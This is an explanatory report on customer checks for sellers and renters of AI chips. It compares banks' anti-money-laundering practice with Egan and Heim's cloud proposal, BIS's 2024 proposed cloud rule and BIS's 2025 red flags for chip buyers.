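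Comparing a transaction with a customer's past ones fails for new customers, who have no history, and new companies are the most likely to be fronts. A patient customer can also make large payments look normal by increasing them gradually. Payments that grow by 10 per cent a month are almost ten times as large after two years. Honest companies' payments often jump suddenly, for example when a start-up spends its first large investment.

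A bank can compare a customer with similar customers even when it has no history for that customer. If restaurants of a certain size deposit about $30,000 in cash a month and one of them deposits $150,000, the bank has a reason to look, even in that restaurant's first month. Choosing the right group is difficult. A customer can describe itself as an "IT consultancy" and join a category in which almost any payment seems normal. If several businesses in a group are laundering money, their deposits also raise the average that the bank uses for comparison.

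The appliance company that ordered $120 million of servers would have failed all three tests. A six-month-old AI company placing the same order would exceed a fixed sum, but it has no history to compare the order with, and its peers vary too much to help, since one company with 20 employees may spend heavily on training a model while another rents a few chips. The seller can learn little from the size of such a customer's order until it knows who is paying.

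### How many alerts become reports

An alert goes to an analyst, who looks at the account and either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. The bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules, has no apparent lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime. The usual minimum is $5,000. The bank does not have to prove anything to file a report, and filing does not freeze the money. FinCEN cautions that the reports can include lawful activity and do not confirm that a crime occurred, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026).

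The best-known figures on what happens to alerts are old. They come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 of its members reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept records, the authorities followed up on a median of 4 per cent of the reports. Multiplying the two rates gives about one follow-up for every 600 alerts.

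That last number is only a rough guide. One report can cover several alerts, some reports begin with a tip from branch staff, and an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The institute was also campaigning for lighter rules. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, more than 98 per cent of alerts would still lead to no follow-up.

The survey also covered customers whom the banks had classed as high-risk, which is closer to what sellers of compute have to do. The banks had about 2.36 million such customers but filed reports on a median of only roughly 6 per cent of them, and the authorities followed up on 0.3 per cent.

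### What the authorities do with the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which has the newest official figures, counts reports but not alerts. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. Officials searched the database more than 63.9 million times, but a single investigation can involve many searches, and a search may not produce anything useful.

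In 88.6 per cent of the cases that tax investigators opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report of some kind, but only 11.7 per cent of investigations began with a report. The reports therefore often help with people investigators are already pursuing. The 88.6 per cent figure also overstates how useful the reports are, because more than 20 million cash reports are filed each year and many honest businesses appear in the database too.

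The share of active Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) cases linked to suspicious activity or cash reports ranged from 15.1 per cent in international terrorism to 47.6 per cent in organised drug crime. Across the five FBI programmes for which FinCEN gives figures, investigation subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the total. That percentage does not measure how many reports prove useful, because other agencies also use them and some become useful only years later. Nobody has a good figure for the share that proves useful. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quotes GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies "usually don't track data on the usefulness of these reports", which leaves FinCEN with little feedback to give banks. GAO has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to collect government-wide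 data on the outcomes of investigations.

FinCEN surveys the officials who use its search tool, and 91 per cent of the roughly 1,400 respondents called the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80 per cent and that it did not check whether non-respondents would have answered differently.

Banks have good reason to file too many reports, just as they do to accept extra false alerts in sanctions screening. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. Greg Baer told the Senate in 2018, on behalf of the large banks, that examiners judged banks by what could be counted, such as alerts and reports, because they did not know which reports had helped to catch anyone (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). In 2026 the US banking regulators proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical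 ones, which could weaken the incentive to file too many reports.

In a survey cited by Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, banks said each suspicious activity report takes an average of 21.41 hours of work, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. The banks probably counted more of the preceding investigation than FinCEN did, and they have an incentive to give a high number.

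### De-risking

If a customer brings in $1,000 a year and a single report on that customer takes 21 hours, the bank may lose money on the account even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Closing the account costs less than investigating it, and closing all accounts of the same kind costs even less. Critics call this "de-risking", although the bank is mainly avoiding costs rather than risk.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied account closures along the US border with Mexico, where banks handle a lot of cash, cross-border trade and business with foreign account holders. In 2016, bank branches in the region filed on average two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties. GAO estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks in the region, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had closed accounts because of money-laundering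 risk. Some of those closures were surely justified, and the estimate covers only the share of banks that closed accounts, so it does not show how many honest people lost one.

In a 2023 strategy, the US Treasury said that banks most often dropped smaller money-transfer firms (many of which serve immigrants sending money home), charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business to offer. It found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. In a report discussed on the podcast AML Conversations, the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, welcomed new humanitarian exemptions but said that groups working in conflict zones still have trouble with bank access.

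Defenders of the rules reply that the rules do not require banks to drop whole groups of customers. Under a risk-based approach, a bank should assess each customer and match its checks to the risk, so a well-run charity in a war zone should face more questions than a village bakery but should keep its account. In February 2025 FATF amended its standards to stress proportionality and to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. The defenders are right about what the rules require, but a bank still loses money on a customer who brings in less than the checks cost.

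Official red flags can also discourage a group from using banks without barring it. In May 2026 President Trump ordered regulators to look for signs that people without legal status were opening accounts or borrowing, and in June FinCEN sent banks more than a dozen red flags. Hussein and Sweet (2026), in *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags' tied to customers in the US illegally*, reported for the Associated Press that the order does not require banks to collect citizenship information but still discourages people without legal status from using banks. Banks have never collected that information, so no reliable public figures show how much risk these customers pose. A compute provider that treated every customer with a Chinese founder as high-risk would have equally little evidence for doing so.

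### Banks as a check on exports

When BIS issued guidance to banks in 2024, it said, "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction", as quoted by the law firm MassPoint. Banks had already begun to look for one kind of forbidden trade. In October 2020, FATF told countries and banks to assess the risk that someone would breach or evade sanctions on proliferation financing (paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction).

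FATF's 2021 guidance lists indicators that a chip seller would recognise, including a customer who deals in controlled equipment without the technical background for it, goods that do not fit the customer's business, and a university connection to trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. But FATF's requirement concerns UN sanctions, which in this field target North Korea and Iran, so it does not cover the sale of AI chips to a Chinese company.

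The United States extended the idea to its export controls. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert about Russia with 22 red flags. The agencies noted that banks can see the documents behind trade loans and the details in payment messages, according to *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A second alert followed in May 2023. By that September, banks had filed reports covering nearly $1 billion, and BIS had used them as leads and to support additions to the Entity List, according to Paul, Weiss' summary, *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*.

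The notice that bears most directly on chips is FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), issued in November. The agencies asked banks to watch for evasion anywhere in the world and named AI chips and graphics processors among the goods to scrutinise. They listed 13 red flags, none of which is the size of the order. The list includes a buyer with almost no web presence, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a price well above the market rate, a delivery address that seems to belong to a logistics company, and an address or owner shared with a party on the Entity List.

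Several of these features also fit honest traders, especially small ones in hubs such as Singapore or Dubai. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings* (2023) concludes that, in practice, banks should give many customers in international trade some extra scrutiny.

In October 2024, BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* reminded banks of General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to finance or service a controlled item with "knowledge" of a violation. The rule also applies to foreign banks. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal sign that BIS could act directly against banks for breaking the export rules.

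BIS recommends that banks check customers, and where appropriate the customers' own customers, against its lists when a customer opens an account and regularly afterwards, and that they review transactions after they go through. A customer on one of these lists can still have a bank account, but the bank should ask whether the customer exports controlled goods and, if so, have it certify that it has adequate controls. BIS does not expect banks to examine every payment before it goes through, but for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, it recommends immediate screening against a narrower set of names, including Chinese military-intelligence users.

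Four red flags carry special weight, because BIS considers that any one of them may amount to "knowledge":

- The customer refuses to give details about the end user, the end use or its own ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A party shares an address with a company on the Entity List or the SDN List, or uses an address that BIS has identified as high-risk.
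- A payment due from a country of concern suddenly comes through another country or company.

A bank that finds one of these risk indicators after a payment should resolve it or refuse further business with the parties. It can resolve the indicator by, for example, obtaining a copy of the export licence or confirming that the goods don't need one. BIS will not confirm to a bank that a licence exists, so the bank has to get the copy from its customer. After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may send the bank information that establishes "knowledge", and the bank may then have to end the relationship.

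In May 2026, FinCEN issued more red flags to help banks spot the front companies and procurement networks of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

For chips, the main weakness is that banks usually see little of the transaction. BIS accepts that exporters generally know more than banks about whether an item is subject to the export rules. A payment message may name a Singapore company and a server maker without mentioning which chips are in the servers. When a customer rents compute, there are no shipping papers, and the payment looks like any other payment to a cloud company.

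## The first schemes for cloud customers, 2023 and 2024

A cloud company knows much more than a customer's bank about how the customer uses compute, including how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and from which internet addresses it logs in. Two early schemes would have used this information. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal focused on a few very large customers, while the US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 covered foreign customers of any size at American cloud companies.

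### Egan and Heim's proposal

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider checks only customers whose total use of compute reaches a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount needed to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. Customers with that much to spend can manage some paperwork, and most would be renting from large companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The government would review the threshold regularly, and could raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

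Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner, using the same 25 per cent test as banks, and record each one's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and find out about anyone the customer sublets it to. Egan and Heim expect customers to have most of this information ready because their banks have already asked for it.

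The provider would then compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile and report any match to the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile could include:

- a place on the SDN List or the Entity List, or another legal bar on obtaining advanced chips
- strong links to a country of concern
- capital or funding of unclear origin
- a home country on FATF's list of high-risk jurisdictions
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

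A match would not automatically end the sale. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access, and a company on the Entity List would need a licence for compute above the threshold. Egan and Heim advised against barring all Chinese customers, who could turn to Chinese chips or providers elsewhere. They preferred that the government first learn what such customers were doing, since a provider can cut off access later.

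Their test for country links covers more than the customer's address. It considers where the company and its owners are based, its board's ties, and whether directors or senior managers currently hold posts at research institutions in a country of concern, as well as internet addresses and large flows of data to or from such a country. These signs vary in reliability. A customer can hide its internet address with cheap software, whereas a director's university post is often public. But many honest AI companies employ people with such posts, and Egan and Heim do not say how many signs make a link "strong".

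They also don't define what counts as a clear source of funding, so a provider would probably have to use banks' methods for tracing where money comes from.

The size indicator compares a request with the world's largest models rather than with the customer's business, so it would flag very few honest customers, but it would also miss a great deal. If the Chinese appliance company that ordered 2,400 H100s had rented them instead and run them at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would have needed more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. At that threshold, the provider would never have had to ask who the company was. Egan and Heim designed their threshold to find developers of the most capable models, and it is much better at that than at finding front companies.

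### Lessons from banking

Egan and Heim drew on the history of bank regulation for their design. US regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more, but customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim conclude that a regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties early, and suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

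Egan and Heim also expect compute customers to copy the structuring that banks encounter. A developer could divide a project into smaller jobs or spread it over several providers. A provider can look for a single customer behind several of its own accounts, but to spot that customer at a competitor, the two companies would have to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim want the government to issue guidance on this. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

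They hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. They also suggested spot checks by government investigators, which would not depend on the register. These could work because so few customers rent compute on this scale.

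A common complaint about the banking rules is their cost. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less because it would involve so few customers, and that seems right as long as the threshold stays high. A lower threshold would catch more front companies but lose much of the saving.

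### From a bill to a number of operations

To apply the threshold, a provider has to convert its bills into operations. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill shows 20,000 × 24 × 90, or 43.2 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the customer achieves 40 per cent of that speed, then:

43.2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

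That is 62 per cent of a 10^26 threshold. Egan and Heim propose warnings at points such as 50 and 80 per cent. This customer would reach the first on day 73. If it kept renting the same chips after the 90 days, it would reach the second on day 116 and the threshold itself on day 145. If the provider had not completed its checks by then, it would have to end the customer's access. In practice the provider would usually know earlier, because a customer who wants thousands of chips has to reserve them and negotiate with the sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few should trigger a warning by accident.

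The bill gives the number of chips and hours but not utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer used, so the provider has to assume a figure. At 25 per cent, the customer in the example would have performed 3.9 × 10^25 operations and triggered no warning. At 100 per cent, the maximum, it would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 and crossed the threshold.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call an estimate of this kind "theoretical". A provider can improve on it with measurements from the machines, such as readings from the chips' own counters, memory traffic and power consumption. The estimate also depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. This implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second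 per chip. At a peak of 10^15, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

Even a correct total can overstate the compute used to train a model, because customers also use compute for trial runs. According to Egan and Heim, these runs may bring the total to two to four times what the final training run needed. A customer that rents 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with between a quarter and a half of that.

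A customer can also train a model for 60 days with one provider, then copy the half-trained model to another and continue there. Neither provider would see a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer with enough chips to train a very large model can be identified from the first day. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also uses a rate. Its threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chips' computing power.

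### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

Operations alone do not show what a customer is doing. A company training a new model and one running a finished model for millions of users can both rent thousands of chips for months. Providers rarely look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible. But providers collect other information for billing and maintenance, and Heim and colleagues sort it by how much it reveals.

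| Information | Examples | Use in a check | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address | Identity | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Upper limit on operations | Hardly |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Type and size of the job | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
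| Data on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Type and size of the job, more precisely | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | What the model is and what it learned from | The provider normally cannot see it |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the training of a very large model to leave a recognisable pattern. Training would occupy tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them and keep them busy at a fairly constant level. The machines would exchange data in the regular patterns that come from dividing one model among many chips. They would exchange little data with the outside internet during the run, whereas a service that answers users' questions has to communicate with them all the time. In six interviews, large and small providers told the researchers that they often already collect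 data on these patterns to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognise patterns of this kind. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a program used data from individual machines to tell apart AI jobs with ten different model designs, and was right 95 per cent of the time. The test was easier than real use because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware and with fairly standard software, and no customer tried to deceive the program.

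Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake can lead to a report to the government. For example, if 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs that it must report, a program with that error rate would find nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 others. Heim and colleagues suggest combining the software with a declaration from the customer of what it intends to run. The provider checks whether the pattern fits the declaration, much as a bank compares payments with the stated purpose of an account, and staff follow up on doubtful cases.

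Their method can support the size indicator but does little for the other two. Power use and network traffic do not show who owns the customer, who paid for the chips or what the model is for. A drug company and a weapons laboratory could produce much the same pattern. Developers also keep changing how they train models, so a provider would have to keep updating its idea of what training looks like.

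### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The government's first scheme for cloud customers was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for espionage or theft and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on the training of large AI models. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in one proposed rule.

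The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. It set no minimum size for a rental and included free trials. A student in Paris who rented one small server would have faced the same basic identity check as a company that rented 10,000 chips.

Each American cloud company would have needed a written customer identification program. The company would collect basic details from everyone to find out which customers were foreign, then verify the identity of the foreign customers and of any foreign beneficial owners. It could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If it could not verify someone, it might refuse the account, restrict it or eventually close it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer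 last used it, and tell BIS each year how often verification had failed.

The proposal would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run programs of their own, and American suppliers to drop any reseller that failed to do so. But it did not treat the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, so a subsidiary in Singapore that sold its own services could have taken on customers without these checks.

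### "Means and source of payment"

At a minimum, the provider had to collect a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet addresses, and "means and source of payment". For the last item, the draft text lists credit card numbers, account numbers, transaction identifiers, cryptocurrency wallets and similar details, which show how the customer pays. This is much narrower than a source-of-funds check, in which a bank asks how the customer got the money.

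Investigators can use payment details to link several accounts that a hacker has paid for with the same card, but the details are much less useful against a front company. If an unknown backer puts $20 million into the bank account of a new company with no revenue, and the company pays the cloud provider from that account, the provider has a genuine account number and has met the requirement. The rule would not require it to ask where the money came from.

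BIS also left out national identity numbers, after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome and was unnecessary. The minimum list had no date of birth either. BIS expected providers to check customers against government lists of known malicious actors, and both details help a reviewer distinguish people with the same name, such as Zhang Wei. A provider that collected only the minimum would have had to rely mostly on the address. Egan and Heim's scheme would have given providers both details, but only for the largest customers.

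### Reports on the training of large models

The proposal also required providers to report when they had "knowledge" that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. BIS defined "knowledge" much as it does in the export rules, so awareness of a high probability would be enough. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft.

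BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the wording could cover all sufficiently large models, whatever their purpose. The October 2023 order had set the provisional threshold at 10^26 operations.

This part of the proposal comes closest to the size indicator, but it treated all foreign customers alike. A British drug company and a Chinese military contractor would have produced the same kind of report, and BIS would have had to find out which one mattered. The proposal did not cover American customers, although Biden's order separately required American developers to report their own large training runs. Heim and colleagues thought that providers should keep records on both foreign and American customers, so that the government could compare a developer's report with a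 provider's. They also pointed out that neither the order nor the proposed rule explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

BIS asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model. A presumption would probably have required the provider to file a report unless it could show that the customer was doing something else.

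The patterns that Heim and colleagues describe are the obvious candidates for grounds to presume that a customer is training a model. A request for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections is a fairly good sign of training, because few customers need them for anything else. Chip-hours alone are a weaker sign, since they would also flag companies that run finished models for many users. Links to a country of concern and unclear funding may be reasons to worry about a customer, but they would be poor grounds for this presumption because they don't indicate whether the customer is training a model.

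### Special measures against countries and persons

The Secretary of Commerce would also have gained the power to restrict accounts directly through two special measures. The first would have let the Secretary prohibit or attach conditions to accounts for customers in a country where a significant number of people obtained or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks. The second would have allowed the same restrictions against a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

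Before acting against a country, the Secretary would consider how much malicious activity came from it, whether attackers had obtained American services there, and whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States. The Secretary would also consult other departments, including State, Defense and the Treasury, and weigh the harm to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

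A country measure was the least targeted use of a country link in either scheme, since it could affect every customer in a country because of what some of them had done. But the Secretary would have needed evidence of cyberattacks, and could not have used the measure simply because a country was under a US arms embargo or was building advanced AI.

### What the checks would cost

BIS estimated the annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. For the low figure, BIS assumed 25 cloud providers, some of which already had suitable procedures. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

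BIS assumed that each identity check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year. That is almost certainly too few for the four large providers that BIS says dominate the market. At $39 a check, a provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million. In the high estimate, keeping the identification programs up to date costs $72.8 million, slightly more than the $71.5 million for all the identity checks.

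These figures cover collecting and verifying details, but they do not include a separate amount for honest customers who give up or go to a foreign provider. BIS also lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. The estimate therefore cannot show whether the rule would have been worth its cost.

### The objections and the fate of the rule

BIS had already asked for comments in September 2021, when it was considering only the identity checks and special measures, and received 21. Many commenters supported better record keeping. Others said skilled attackers would get around identity checks. Most worried about the cost, and several asked for rules that let each provider match its checks to its risks. Commenters also reported that providers had no uniform practice, although most providers asked for at least an email address and a payment method.

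Some commenters wanted to exempt providers with good security practices from the identity rules, while others thought this would defeat the purpose of the order. Some warned that special measures would lead foreign customers to move to cloud companies outside the United States.

The January 2024 proposal adopted several of these suggestions. It let providers design their own programs, left out foreign subsidiaries, and offered an exemption to companies with an approved program against abuse. To qualify, a provider would have to identify red flags, look for them and respond to them. The draft's examples include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and warnings from victims or the police. None concerns a customer's ownership, funding or demand for compute.

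The main dispute was over the decision to check all foreign customers. Heim and colleagues cite criticism from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, that such checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. The first objection is persuasive for small accounts, since a hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen identity or a foreign provider. It is weaker for very large accounts, because few providers can supply 20,000 connected chips and a customer would have to maintain a false identity through months of negotiation and payment.

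The 2021 comments came two years before Biden's order, so they do not address the reports on AI training or the question about red flags. BIS accepted comments on the full proposal until 29 April 2024.

The rule BIS published in January 2024 was only a proposal, and no cloud company had to follow it, though some vendors' websites describe it as binding. BIS expected to give companies up to a year to comply after it issued a final version. It had not issued one by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the original basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so BIS could still have gone ahead with identity checks for foreign customers.

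## The US list of warning signs for chip buyers, May 2025

On 13 May 2025, while the proposed rule for cloud customers was still unfinished, BIS published a list of warning signs for companies that sell the chips themselves. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. It lists eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions that sellers should take with new customers and with companies that rent out compute.

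The previous day, BIS had announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, according to *Rescind and Replace* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Without it, BIS depended more on sellers to notice suspicious buyers. It published the list together with its policy statement on AI training and a warning against using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend.

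### The flags and actions, sorted by what they test

| What it tests | Red flags | Due diligence actions |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a country of concern | The buyer's address is in a country that needs a licence for the chips; the seller does not know where the chips will go or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Trace the customer's ownership; tell customers which destinations need a licence |
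| Identity and premises | A home address and no other site, for more chips than one person would use; almost no web presence, or English and foreign-language websites that disagree; an address the same as or similar to that of a party on a US restricted list; an end user at a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Check when the company was founded |
| Size of the order | No advanced chips before October 2022; a significant increase since then; a recipient whose business does not normally need many such chips | Check that the order fits the customer's business |
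| Ability to run the chips | The data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space | Get a written statement from the data center, and ideally visit it |
| The customer's own customers | A company that rents out compute does not or cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China | Get a signed end-user certificate; look harder at data centers of 10 megawatts or more |

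Much of the list will be familiar to sellers of ordinary electronics. The law firm Miller & Chevalier traces the flags about web presence and shell-company addresses to earlier BIS guidance on diversion to Russia and Iran. It says BIS tailored other flags to AI chips, including the comparison with 2022 and the questions about infrastructure.

### Country links and false fronts

A red flag for buyers with addresses in China or Russia adds little, since the seller already needs a licence to deliver there. The same flag covers some Middle Eastern countries, where an honest buyer may well have a licence or be waiting for one.

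The flag about headquarters is more useful. A Chinese company can order through a subsidiary in another country, so BIS treats it as suspicious if the customer won't say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or if the seller can't find out. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It also reported that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences through a gap in enforcement, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).

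The seller should also worry if it does not know where the chips will end up. But the billing address often differs from the delivery address for ordinary reasons. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18 per cent of its revenue, while less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from shipments to Singapore. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, adds that some of those products ended up in China. A seller can therefore learn little about a customer from a Singapore invoice, but it has good reason to wait if it cannot get an installation address for the same order.

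The flags about identity and premises are meant to catch shell companies. A shell company may be registered at a law office and have its chips delivered to a freight company that sends them on. But an honest start-up may also be registered at its lawyer's office, and may have a one-page website because it does not want competitors to know what it is building. Large office buildings can house hundreds of companies, so sharing an address with a listed party is weak evidence unless the two also share a floor, a telephone number or a director.

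The home-address flag, which BIS words more carefully than most, applies only if the customer gives no other location for the chips and has ordered more than a private person would use. It does not apply to a hobbyist who orders two chips, or to a founder who works from home but names the data center where the servers will run.

### Comparing orders with October 2022

Two of the flags about size use October 2022, when the US chip controls began, as a dividing line. BIS flags customers who received no advanced chips before that date, and customers who did but have received significantly more since, because Chinese buyers who can no longer order directly may order through companies in other countries.

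The first of these flags fits every company founded since October 2022. It also fits hospitals, banks and universities that existed earlier but started using AI later. Because the flag has no end date, it covers more companies each year. In May 2025 a flagged company could be two and a half years old, and by December 2026 it could be four. BIS also recommends checking the date of incorporation, but this adds little for these companies because it largely measures the same thing.

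Older customers can still meet the second flag, and BIS does not say how large an increase must be to count as "significant". Together the two flags leave out only customers who bought advanced chips before October 2022 and have not bought many more since. AI has grown so fast that very few active buyers can fit that description. The flags may still be useful alongside others, but a seller that investigated everyone who met either one would be investigating most of its customers.

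The flags are also awkward to apply. Arnold & Porter note that a company has to monitor its transactions to detect an increase. Even then, its records cover only its own sales, so a customer that switched from a competitor would look like a new buyer.

A better test of size is whether the recipient's business would normally need a large quantity of advanced chips. BIS gives mail centers, freight forwarders, financial institutions and retailers outside electronics as examples of recipients that would not. A smuggler might name such a company on the shipping papers to hide the real user. The order may also be innocent, since a leasing company or bank may own servers that its client will use. The seller can usually find out by asking for the lease and the client's name.

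None of the flags sets a threshold for the number of chips or the price. BIS instead compares an order with the customer's past, its business or one person's needs, so customers can't avoid a flag by staying just below a fixed limit. However, two sellers can reach different conclusions about the same order.

### Power, cooling and the 10-megawatt level

Advanced chips need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling. The 2,400 chips that the appliance company ordered would therefore need about 3.4 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office has available. If the delivery address doesn't have that much power, the chips are probably going somewhere else.

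This is one of the harder flags for a front company to get around, because a building with several megawatts of power and cooling takes far more money and time to set up than a website. The wording weakens the flag, though, because it only covers a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" its capacity, and a dishonest operator can falsely affirm it.

BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers and that the end user has permission to operate there. It describes site visits, or checks by independent certified auditors, as best practice. A statement from an independent data center is stronger evidence than one from the customer, since the operator has a business to protect. If the customer owns the data center, the seller needs a site visit. Even a visit only shows that the site could run the chips, and someone could still move them later.

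Honest buyers often fail this test at first because they order chips before their building is ready. A seller could ask for the construction contract and the agreement with the electricity company, and deliver the servers in stages as power becomes available.

The seventh due diligence action uses power as a measure of scale. It asks sellers to establish whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, and BIS wants additional scrutiny for sites at or above that level. BIS gives no equivalent in chips, but for H100s the calculation is simple:

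10,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 7,100 chips

At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many H100s would perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and take around 13 months to reach 10^26. If a newer chip drew 2 kilowatts in all, a site would reach 10 megawatts with 5,000 of them, although each would do more work than an H100.

BIS chose the 10-megawatt threshold because a large data center may be able to rent many chips to companies in countries of concern, which could use them to train models with military or intelligence uses. The threshold therefore has more to do with who rents the chips than with whether the site can run them. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes most of the due diligence measures as consistent with BIS's older advice but identifies the threshold as new.

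The power level applies to the site rather than the order. A customer who puts ten servers in a 50-megawatt data center would attract the extra scrutiny, while one who fills a 9-megawatt site would not. A buyer could also stay below the level by dividing 7,200 chips among three 3.4-megawatt sites.

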